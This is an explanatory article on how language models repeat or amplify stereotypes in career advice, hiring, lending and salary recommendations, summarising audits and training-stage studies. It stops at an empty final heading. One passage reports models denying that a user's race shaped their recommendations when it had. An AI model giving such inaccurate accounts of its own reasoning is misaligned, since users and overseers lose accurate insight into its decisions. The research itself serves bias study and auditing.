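# Stereotype amplification by language models in recommendations and decisions

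## What counts as repeating a stereotype, and what counts as amplifying one?

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group that someone applies to a person because they belong to that group. Examples include the beliefs that women make better nurses than engineers and that older workers are slow with computers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reproduce stereotypes in their output. People now ask these models for advice on careers, pay and purchases, and companies use them to help sort applicants for jobs and loans. Researchers who measure how the output differs between groups often reach conflicting results, partly because they compare it with different baselines.

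A language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. After "The engineer was late because", a model might give "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 15%. Over thousands of runs, such probabilities become the proportions of men and women among the engineers the model describes. If the software always picks the most likely token, every engineer in this example is a man.

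The probabilities come from two broad stages of training, and either stage can change how the model portrays a group. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and behave as they prefer, usually with example answers and then with pairs of answers in which one ranks above the other.

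### Advice to a person, decisions about a person

In a recommendation task, the model suggests options or gives advice to the person asking. For example, a school-leaver might give a chatbot her grades and interests and ask which careers would suit her. If the answer leaves out engineering because she is a girl, she bears the harm and will probably never notice, since she does not see what a boy with the same grades would be told.

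In a decision task, the model scores, ranks, accepts or rejects a person on behalf of someone else. For example, an employer might paste in 200 applications and ask for the best ten. The harm falls mainly on rejected applicants, who lose the job, did not choose the tool and may not know the employer used one. The employer may also lose good candidates.

Employers and lenders already use AI for work of this kind, though surveys seldom separate language models from older software. SHRM, a US human-resources association, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of their organisations, 39% used AI in HR, and 27% reported using it in recruiting, for tasks such as parsing résumés and matching candidates with vacancies. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR.

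The broadest recent survey of AI in lending is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) from CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Of the 352 financial firms surveyed, 54% were piloting or had deployed AI in credit risk and underwriting, and 71% used generative AI, the category that includes language models. About two-thirds did not monitor their AI for bias. These figures don't prove that a language model decided anyone's loan, because lenders have long scored credit with conventional statistical models, and the firms volunteered for the survey. The evidence for language models is stronger in consumer-facing processes, where 55% of banks surveyed by the EU's banking authority used general-purpose or agentic AI, with fraud detection among the most common uses (EBA, 2025). In the United States, Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter 26-05* (2026), which sets out a governance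 framework for lenders' AI, describes the technology as "rapidly reshaping the mortgage landscape".

### Three verdicts on one number

A model repeats a stereotype when its output shows a group difference about as large as the one in a stated baseline. It amplifies the stereotype when the difference is larger than in the baseline, and reverses it when the output favours the group that the older stereotype disadvantages. Repetition and amplification are defined only relative to a stated baseline, which is also needed to measure the size of a reversal.

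Suppose people think of tram inspection as men's work. Women hold 30% of the jobs but make up 10% of the tram inspectors in a chatbot's training text. Equal numbers of men and women with the same qualifications ask the chatbot for career advice, and a researcher measures the share of women among the people to whom it suggests the job. If the chatbot treated equally qualified men and women the same, that share would be 50%.

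| Women's share in the output | Against labour statistics (30%) | Against training text (10%) | Against equal treatment (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Repetition | Smaller difference than the baseline | Amplification |
| 10% | Amplification | Repetition | Amplification |
| 60% | Reversal, 30 points above | Reversal, 50 points above | Reversal, 10 points above |

A researcher could truthfully report the 30% output as accurate, as an improvement on the training text or as discrimination. The 60% output counts as a reversal in every column only because women are not a majority in any of the three baselines. In a country where women held 60% of these jobs, the same output would repeat the local labour statistics.

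### Where the baselines come from

Researchers who study how models depict the workforce usually use labour statistics as the baseline. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models invent more than 1.5 million people across 41 US occupations and compared their race and gender with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They distinguish five patterns: a model's output can match the real figures, exaggerate existing skews, dampen them, raise a group's share in every occupation, or lower it in every occupation. They use a regression to separate the two overall shifts from exaggeration.

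In 27 of their 164 combinations of occupation and model, the majority gender in the output was the opposite of the majority in the workforce. In 20 of those 27, the model generated mostly women for an occupation in which most workers are men. Women are 20% of US software developers, for example, but 85% of those that Google's Gemini 2.5 generated. Numbers like these show which associations a model holds, but not how it would treat a real applicant, because inventing a developer is neither a recommendation nor a decision.

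Labour statistics are also limited as a benchmark. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are a "descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". A workforce may be 80% male partly because employers turned women away, and output that matches it is accurate but still reproduces the effects of that discrimination.

The second baseline, training text, comes from an older line of research on image recognition. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) compared how strongly activities such as cooking were associated with one gender in the training images and in the system's predictions. Under this definition, a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions "at a higher rate for some groups" than expected from the training data, as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) puts it. The definition is not meant to measure fairness between groups. A model can predict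 a label at very different rates for men and women and show no amplification if the training data contained the same difference, as the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains.

For language models, this comparison requires access to the training text, which most companies keep private. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, could make it because the developers of OLMo 7B, a small model from 2024, published theirs. They searched the text for 220 occupations, counted the gendered words in the same sentences, and then had the model write about the same occupations. Their measure is an average difference:

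$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} (GP_o - TS_o)$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of occupations, $GP_o$ is the share of generated texts about occupation $o$ that refer to women, and $TS_o$ is the corresponding share in the training text. A negative value means that women appear less often in the output than in the training text. A positive value, called amplification in the paper, means that women appear more often in the output, which weakens the stereotype where the training text already under-represents them.

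Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words in the text, so women were scarcer there than in the US workforce. The version of OLMo with only pretraining under-represented them even more, while the version with full post-training over-represented them in most occupations. These results no longer describe current products, but they illustrate a general difference between the two baselines. Where the text already under-represents women, a model that copied it perfectly would show no amplification relative to the text but clear amplification relative to labour statistics. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) likewise warns that a score of zero on its own measure does not mean the predictions are unbiased.

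Equal treatment, the third baseline, needs no statistics about the world. Researchers give a model two people who are identical except for a sign of group membership, and any consistent difference in the result counts against the model. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) applied this baseline to hiring in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They wrote 100 résumés and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in details that hint at ethnicity and gender. When a model compared a version with the original, a fair result was a win rate of 0.5. When it scored all 41 résumés separately for a job, a fair result was the same score for each. This test works only if the added details are irrelevant to the work, so the team excluded vacancies that asked for a particular language or ethnicity.

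Some models pass one of these tests and fail another. The US figures in the study by van der Linden and colleagues have a median pay gap of $7,592 in favour of men across the occupations with usable data. Three of the four models gave their invented men and women the same median salary, which is equal treatment but a poor description of American pay. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, found a starker case when they asked models to fill in people's politics. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, made nearly everyone a liberal whatever ethnicity the name suggested, so it treated the groups almost alike but was far from the actual distribution of political views in each.

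The sensible baseline therefore depends on the task. For decisions about individuals, the natural baseline is equal treatment. A workforce that is 30% female does not excuse a screening tool that shortlists 30% women from an equally qualified pool of men and women. Labour statistics are suited to checking whether a model describes the world accurately, and training text is most useful for finding where a distortion came from.

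### Why deleting the name is not enough

A model can treat groups differently only if something in the input varies with the group. An identity cue is anything in the input that signals a group, such as a name, a pronoun, a dialect, membership of a club or a plain statement of identity. A proxy is a feature that seems neutral but is correlated with a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or religion on which the law restricts different treatment. The standard example is a home address in a place with segregated neighbourhoods. The two categories overlap, since a model may infer race from an address. But a proxy can also disadvantage a group without any such inference, because the group's members share the feature more often.

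A stronger cue can widen the gap between groups. Command R+, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, made 25% of men and 4% of women conservative when only a first name indicated gender. When the prompt stated the gender outright, the figures were 70% and 18%, so the gap grew from about 20 points to 52. Names also signal some groups more clearly than others. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), researchers asked four models to guess the race of job candidates from an honorific and name alone. The models identified Arab names in 93.5% of answers and Black names in 45.8%. When they were given the full application, including affiliations and languages, they identified both groups at least 98.5% of the time.

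Much of the signal therefore comes from details other than the name. Tan and colleagues tested this with résumés that contained no names, only languages, club activities, volunteering and hobbies. All 18 of their models could infer the candidate's ethnicity and gender. On the F1 scale, where 1 means perfect classification, they scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. The models inferred ethnicity mostly from languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 for ethnicity with every detail present and 0.130 with all of them removed, including languages. The models inferred gender from hobbies and activities.

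Those scores are probably near the upper limit, because the team chose stereotypical details (Bharatanatyam dance for Indian women, building custom PCs for men) and few real résumés contain details this stereotypical. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports a more mixed result for German résumés written by language models. After the researchers removed identifying details and gendered wording, gender was still easy to recover, partly from ordinary words such as *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented), but ethnicity was recoverable only weakly. Because models wrote the résumés, some of the gender signal may reflect how models write about men and women rather than how people write about themselves.

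*Beyond the Name* (2026) points out that software can delete a name, a nationality or a declared language by rule, because each has its own field. A volunteering entry in free text is harder to catch, and some of the fields that can reveal an applicant's group are part of a loan application. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in neighbourhood and didn't mention the applicant's race. Three of the four models denied the application significantly more often when it came from an area with a large minority population. However, the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which is a much more obvious proxy for race than a postcode alone. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), models quoted different interest rates even when the only hint of race was less direct, such as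 the university the borrower had attended.

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means a neutral practice that harms one protected group more than another without sufficient justification. A model that marks down a résumé because of a stated religion fits the description of disparate treatment, while one that marks down every applicant from certain postcodes looks more like disparate impact. The legal tests depend on more than the form of the input, however.

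## Do models exaggerate real differences between groups, and why?

Most of the models that researchers have tested exaggerate gender differences between occupations, compared with labour statistics. In their output, a job done mostly by one gender becomes a job done almost entirely by that gender. The same models also raise or lower some groups' shares in nearly every occupation. Researchers measure the two distortions separately because they can cancel out in an average and seem to come from different stages of training.

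### Separating a shift from exaggeration

Researchers usually measure exaggeration with a regression. They plot each occupation with a group's real share on the horizontal axis and its share in the model's output on the vertical axis, then fit a curve through the points. The approach comes from work on image search. In 2015 Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, found that search results exaggerated stereotypes and underrepresented women overall. They also found that changing the gender mix of the results could change people's estimates of the real workforce.

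The calculation works with odds instead of percentages, because percentages stop at 0 and 100 and an occupation that is 95% female can't gain another ten points. A share of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit, has no upper or lower limit. On that scale the curve is a straight line:

$$\text{logit}(m_o) = \text{logit}(c) + \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(r_o) - \text{logit}(c)]$$

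Here $r_o$ is the group's real share of occupation $o$, $m_o$ is its share in the output, and $c$ is a central value, usually the share in the median occupation. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the output matches the statistics. The intercept $\alpha$ is a uniform shift that moves every occupation in the same direction. The slope $\beta$ measures exaggeration. Values above 1 push occupations away from $c$, and values below 1 pull them towards it.

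Suppose the median occupation is 36% female, which gives odds of 0.5625, and the model has a slope of 2 and no shift. An occupation that is 20% female has odds of 0.25, lower by a factor of 2.25. The slope squares that factor to about 5.06, so the odds in the output are 0.5625/5.06, or 0.11, and women's share falls to 10%. The table compares this with a pure shift large enough to raise women's share of the median occupation by ten points.

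| Women's real share | Output with slope 2 and no shift | Output with a shift and slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 27% |
| 36% | 36% | 46% |
| 50% | 64% | 60% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% |

In the 50% row, an evenly split occupation becomes 64% female under pure exaggeration because it already has more women than the typical occupation in the set. The method measures exaggeration from that typical occupation, which may not be evenly split.

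### Four models against US labour statistics

In the largest study of this kind, van der Linden and colleagues generated the 1.5 million invented workers mentioned in the previous section. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers, such as a chef in the United States, with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. Each request was a separate conversation at default settings, with no instruction about diversity. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

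For gender, all four models produced an S-shaped curve. Women's share in the output stays near zero across the male-dominated occupations, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%. The team entered the real share as a plain percentage, so their published slopes can't be compared directly with the slope of 2 in the example. The table shows the equivalent slopes near the centre, calculated by multiplying the published slopes by 0.36 × 0.64.

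| Model | Shift in women's share at the median occupation | Equivalent slope near the centre | Share of the commoner gender in a typical occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 points | 3.4 | 99% |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 points | 4.5 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 points | 6.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 points | 1.6 | 89% |

The evidence of exaggeration is fairly strong for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, but weaker for Gemini. These slopes come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that strongly influence the fitted curve. An ordinary regression on the same data gives equivalent slopes of between 2.2 and 2.7 for the first three models, but only about 1.1 for Gemini, which indicates almost no exaggeration.

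The direction of Gemini's shift is even less certain. The ordinary regression puts its output at about 37% women for the median occupation, a point above the real figure, while the robust method puts it 7.6 points below. Gemini also made the most reversals of any model. In one, it portrayed a workforce of engineers that is 15% female as 78% female, and the robust method probably discounts cases like that. The uncertainty about Gemini matters because the paper's pooled figure for all four models is a shift of −6.1 points, although three of the four shifted towards women and the simple averages show women modestly over-represented.

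The distortions by race were larger. The last column of this table gives the paper's own summary of the slope on the percentage scale. Positive numbers mean exaggeration.

| Group | Average difference from the workforce | Shift at the median occupation | Slope above or below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | −32.1 points | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 points | −10.8 points | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 points | +9.4 points | +0.43 |
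| Asian | +12 points | +3.4 points | +2.10 |

The models nearly erased Black workers rather than exaggerating their share, except in a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output. In an occupation where about 11% of real workers are Black, the fitted share in the output is roughly 0.3%. The slope is below 1 because the curve is almost flat near zero, so it doesn't show that the models softened a stereotype.

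The surplus of Asian workers is concentrated in a few occupations. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 percentage points, and DeepSeek overstated the Asian share of librarians by 82 points. At the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek all generated slightly too few Asian workers. The four models overstated the Hispanic share most for housekeepers, by about 48 points.

Part of the shortfall in white workers comes from labelling. US statistics count a worker who is both white and Hispanic in both categories, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of the people they generated. For example, about a third of real cooks fall into more than one category, compared with almost none of the generated cooks.

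### How far each occupation collapses to one profile

A regression compares averages across occupations. It doesn't show whether a model varies its answers within one. For that, van der Linden and colleagues used Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of outcomes is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Each $p_i$ is one group's share. With two genders, an even split has an entropy of 1, a 90:10 split about 0.47 and a single-gender occupation 0. The real occupations averaged 0.66, the entropy of an 83:17 split. Mistral averaged 0.15, GPT-4 0.30 and Gemini 0.45. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every generated worker the same gender.

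Race varied more. The maximum score with four groups is 2, and the real workforce averaged about 1.3. Gemini nearly matched it at 1.26, while the other three models scored between 0.62 and 0.83. But even Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic, so a model can come close to the real average and still show almost no racial variation in some occupations.

The gendered pattern persisted in somewhat newer models. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked 12 models, including the GPT-5 family, to invent 10,000 people each, without specifying their occupations. The invented women clustered in creative work, healthcare, marketing and human resources, and publishing.

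### How 60:40 becomes 100:0

As with the engineer in the previous section, the result depends on how the software picks from the model's probabilities. If a model gives a 60% chance that a manager in a story is a woman, random draws will produce about 60 women in 100 stories, while always picking the most likely option will make all 100 managers women.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks among possible answers. The software raises each answer's probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A 60:40 split stays the same at a temperature of 1, becomes 69:31 at 0.5, and approaches 100:0 as the temperature nears 0.

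Temperature doesn't explain everything, because models collapse onto one answer even at settings that should allow variation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a post-trained model correctly described a distribution as a 70:30 split, but gave the same answer all 200 times it was asked to draw one outcome from it. On some questions, the top two options differed by more than 14 in natural-log probability, making the favourite over a million times as likely as the runner-up. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had found that models of that period could often state the spread of human opinion more accurately than they could simulate it.

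A likely cause is that post-training scores answers one at a time. If raters prefer one answer in 60% of cases and the alternative in 40%, a model that varies its answers in the same proportions will match the rater 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always gives the more popular answer will match 60%. Training therefore rewards the model that never varies, and no single score reflects that it gave the same answer 100 times.

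An experiment by Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, supports this account. Before extra training, their four small open models were between 25 and 36 points away from an even gender split, averaged over occupations. The team then applied direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. In one version, the better answer was a man as often as a woman. The average distance rose to 50 points, the maximum, meaning every occupation had become all male or all female. Other training methods may have different effects, and the team's own fine-tuning towards a target distribution came much closer to an even split.

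Collapse can produce the S-shaped curve even when the model's associations aren't exaggerated. If a model's probabilities matched the labour statistics exactly but it always chose the likelier gender, it would generate no women for occupations that are less than 50% female and only women for those above 50%, which is the steepest curve possible. A steep slope is therefore weak evidence about the model's associations, but good evidence about what users will see.

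But a model with accurate probabilities would never reverse a majority, and the four models did so in 27 of 164 cases. For example, women are 23% of US chefs, yet the models made 59% to 100% of chefs women. For GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, the fitted curve reaches 50% women in occupations where women hold only about 37% of real jobs. Most likely, these models' probabilities are skewed towards women in the middle of the range, and collapse then makes nearly all the outputs the same gender.

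The same arithmetic applies to decisions. If a model rates applicants from one group slightly higher than equally good applicants from another, and always picks the applicant with the higher rating, the first group can win almost every time.

### Which stage of training is responsible?

Audits of finished products can't show where a distortion began. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect shared influences such as web text, because models from four companies make similar errors. Researchers can check more directly with the OLMo models, since the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training text and the versions saved between training stages.

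Thaler and colleagues compared gender representation in OLMo 7B's output with that in Dolma, its pretraining text. They used up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each occupation and more than three million responses from three versions of the model. The base version had only pretraining, the second also had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the third was further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how many percentage points women's share in the output was above or below their share in Dolma.

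| Sector | Base model | After example answers | After preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |

As described earlier, the base model amplified the shortage of women, and it did so in nearly every sector except cleaning. Its output was also more lopsided than Dolma, with occupations on average 35 points away from an even split, compared with 25 points in Dolma. Changing the prompt wording or the sampling settings made little difference.

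Post-training made the output less lopsided. The average distance from an even gender split fell to 21 points after training on example answers, then rose to 25 after training on preference pairs, the same as in Dolma. By then women were over-represented in most occupations, but their share had grown least in the manual trades. Compared with Dolma, it rose by about 51 points in engineering and architecture jobs but by only 10 in construction jobs, although Dolma had few women in either sector.

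The post-training data may partly explain this. The example answers still leaned male (61% to 39%), but less than Dolma did. In the preference data, the preferred answers had a smaller male skew (12.8%) than the rejected ones (20.4%), so the training may have pushed the model away from male-heavy text.

The base model completed sentences such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", while the later versions answered requests to describe a person, so some of the jump between them may come from the change of prompt.

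*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. The study tested the model at four points: after pretraining, after training on example answers, after training on preference pairs, and after reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. At each point, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations from prompts that did not specify their gender. A second model labelled the gender of the main character in 9,600 stories. Its labels were right 90.5% of the time on stories where the gender was known.

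The odds that the character was a woman rose to 2.31 times the base model's after training on the example answers, 2.77 times after the preference pairs and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. At that last ratio, an occupation that was 50% female in the base model's stories becomes 76% female, and one that was 5% female becomes 14% female. The increase over the base model is clear, but the order of the later stages is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62).

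Simple word counts in the fine-tuning data don't explain the result. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more common than male ones across some 2.1 million examples, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. However, the check on occupations covered only the user's side of each exchange, so it could have missed a skew in the answers, which are what the model learns to write. The base model also received a different kind of prompt, as in the study of OLMo 7B.

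When the prompt stated the character's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After training on example answers, the women's stories were about half a standard deviation less varied than the men's. Post-training had made the men's stories much more varied and the women's only a little more varied. A model can therefore write about more women while varying their stories less than men's.

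These results, in which post-training adds women almost everywhere, are compatible with the finding that models exaggerate stereotypes. Gadhia and colleagues estimated one multiplier per training stage for all 15 occupations, which corresponds to the intercept $\alpha$. Their regression has no term for a change in the slope $\beta$, so it can't show whether post-training weakened the association between men and engineering. An upward shift can coexist with a steep slope, and van der Linden and colleagues found both in GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek.

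The same jobs also change across the studies. In the four-model audit, women gained most in professional roles such as engineer, software developer and biologist, while truck drivers, construction workers and electricians stayed male. The same pattern appeared in OLMo 7B after post-training. In OLMo 3, the odds of a female carpenter were less than 1% of the odds of a female artist across all training stages combined. The evidence fits an account in which pretraining produces the ranking of occupations from male to female, and post-training raises women's share without removing it.

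The two OLMo studies got conflicting results for base models. OLMo 7B's base version generated fewer women than its training text, which had fewer than the workforce. OLMo 3's base version generated more women than the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations studied. The models were trained differently, and only the newer study's prompts asked the model to fill in a name and gender. Running both sets of prompts on both models would show which difference matters. Until then, it isn't safe to assume that pretraining always leads models to generate fewer women.

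### New biases from trial and error

Besides the biases they learn in training, models can develop new ones during a task, even about groups that don't exist. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a game that psychologists had used with people in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. The model advises the mayor of an invented city, whose residents belong to four groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a vacancy and one applicant from each group, picks one, and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded, earning a point if so.

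The 20 jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, though the model isn't told this. Equal treatment is the only possible baseline, because there are no labour statistics for the Tufa and the training text contains no stereotypes about them.

The team measured segregation with a stratification index based on entropy. They calculated the entropy of each group's hires across the four job classes, averaged the results and subtracted the average from 2, the maximum entropy for four classes. A score of 0 means every group is spread evenly across the classes, and 2 means each group works in only one class. Random hiring scores 0.25, because with only about ten hires per group, chance makes the spread uneven.

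Human players scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39 over 30 runs per condition. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without written reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Qwen 2.5 72B with written reasoning scored lowest among the leading models, at 0.89.

This happens because the model explores too little. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, which happens nine times in ten, the model tends to hire another Tufa as the next doctor, so it gets no evidence about how an Aima doctor would have done. The group assigned to each kind of job changed from run to run, which suggests that early results mattered more than any association with the invented names.

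Every strategy in this game earns 36 points on average, so a model told only to maximise points can segregate the city without lowering its expected score. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each group was best at one class of job, with a 90% success rate against 75% to 85% for the others. Afterwards, the two models they tested correctly identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't improve their accuracy.

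Newer and larger models segregated more. In the version without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models with better scores on BBQ, a standard test of bias in answers to single questions, tended to do worse in the game, so a model that passes such a test may still form biases over a long series of decisions. The study covers models only up to 2025, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

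Real hiring differs from the game in ways that could weaken the effect. Employers rarely learn within minutes whether a hire worked out, and they know much more about applicants than which group they belong to. When the team changed the task to resettling refugees and added each person's age and education, the index fell by 0.70 on average, and most models came close to random assignment. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at around 0.7. The risk is greatest for systems that store the results of earlier decisions and use them in later ones.

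Raising the temperature to 1.5 to add randomness produced no significant change in three of the four models tested, and asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes. Changing the objective worked much better. The team offered a bonus for variety that shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same class of job, and nearly every model except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would. However, such a bonus can reduce the number of successful hires when applicants from different groups differ in relevant ways, such as education.

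## Do recommendations change with who is asking?

Recommendations do change with who is asking, but how much depends on the cue and the request. Models change their suggestions a great deal when users state their race, less when a detail only hints at it, and very little in the average ChatGPT conversation when only the user's name differs. These results are harder to judge than those on invented workers, because some users want advice that reflects who they are.

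### Identity stated openly or revealed by accident

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, simulated Americans seeking help choosing a university or a neighbourhood. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race, some stated it with a phrase such as "keep in mind, I am Black", and others revealed it indirectly, through dialect or a detail such as a sport or a charity. The team sent about 120,000 requests to seven models of the time and used government statistics to calculate the average share of the user's racial group in the places recommended.

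In one example about college recommendations, a student who reveals nothing about herself gets a list of prestigious universities that historically admitted mostly white students. A student who states that she is Black gets a list of historically Black colleges and universities, whose mission is to educate Black Americans. The list also changes for a student who mentions only that she volunteers with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, even though she hasn't asked the model to consider her race and may not be Black.

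Openly stated race had the largest effect. Associated details had a smaller but consistently significant effect, while dialect alone made little difference. The team then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. These selected results show the average percentage of people in the recommended places who belonged to the user's own group.

| Model, user and request | No identity revealed | Model denied that race mattered | Model admitted that race mattered |
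|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Black, universities | 9.4 | 11.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, Black, universities | 11.2 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Black, neighbourhoods | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Hispanic, universities | 5.8 | 10.1 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o, white, universities | 77.6 | 79.0 | never admitted |

The models usually admitted the influence of race when the user had stated it, unless the user was white. When the cue was indirect, they admitted it in at most 7.7% of cases. Their denials were often false, although indirect cues had a much smaller effect than stated race. The effect of indirect cues ranged from almost nothing to about eight percentage points. A model has no record of the list it would have given someone else, so its answer about the influence of race is an unreliable guess based on the conversation.

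White users got much the same list whether or not they mentioned their race. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models' default suits white users best. The similarity between the lists supports this more strongly than the high white share in the table, which is weak evidence because white people are the largest group at most US universities and almost any list would have a high white share.

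### Which jobs, and how much to ask for

*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (Salinas, Shah and colleagues, 2023), an early study of career advice, found a striking difference by nationality. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and Meta's first LLaMA for job ideas for a friend who had just lost a job and might have to leave the United States for a named country. They compared 19 countries and two pronouns, with three wordings and 50 answers for each combination.

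In two of the three wordings, GPT-3.5 suggested engineering or software work in over 90% of answers for every nationality except Mexican. For Mexicans, the figure was below 15% in all three. The median salary it suggested was $30,000 for Mexican men, $29,000 for Mexican women, and at least $85,000 for every other nationality. LLaMA also gave Mexicans the lowest salaries, but by a smaller margin.

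Both models suggested trades such as plumbing and welding more often to men, and assistant and administrative jobs more often to women. GPT-3.5's suggestions often followed the gender split in US labour statistics, but it quoted almost equal pay for men and women.

For prompts that named no country, GPT-3.5's median salary was $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women, much closer to the Mexican figures than to any others. These prompts also didn't mention leaving the country, as the others did. A researcher who used them as the neutral baseline would have concluded that the model treated Mexicans almost normally and gave everyone else much higher salaries than normal.

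Later models still gave unequal advice on pay. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested four 2024 models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with prompts in which users stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and asked what salary to request for a specialist job in Denver. The prompts covered junior and senior posts in five fields, and each model answered each version 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between two identities, 111 (27.8%) showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. Where the suggested salaries differed, they tended to be lower for women, Hispanic people, other people of colour and refugees, and higher for expatriates.

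That count shows how often the advice differed but not by how much. If a model gives nearly the same figure every time, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The team also combined the identities with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. Male Asian expatriates got significantly higher figures than female Hispanic refugees in 35 of 40 tests, but these two extremes don't represent a typical pair of users.

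The same study shows why a conventional test can miss the problem, since the identities that changed the models' advice barely affected their test scores. When the team told the four models to take on these identities themselves and answer multiple-choice questions, only 5 of 720 score comparisons were significant.

### Advice about somebody else

Users also ask for advice about other people, who bear the consequences without taking part in the conversation. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) tested such requests with 42 prompts and 40 names associated with Black or white men or women. The prompts covered purchases, chess matches, elections, sports drafts and starting salaries. The researchers ran each combination 100 times and collected 168,000 answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4.

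GPT-4 suggested offering much less for a bicycle or car if the seller had a name associated with Black people and the prompt gave no further details, which might save the user money at the seller's expense. Across the scenarios other than sport, names associated with Black women produced the worst results. In basketball, the advice favoured Black players, which also matches a stereotype. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, showed broadly similar patterns.

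Adding detail to the prompt had mixed effects. Giving the make, model and year of a car reduced the gaps, but describing a house created a racial gap where there had been none. Some of GPT-4's answers included an explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Giving a market value, such as $500 for the bicycle, made the offers virtually identical. The most likely explanation is that the models used the name to estimate an item's value when the prompt didn't give one.

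### How ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's name

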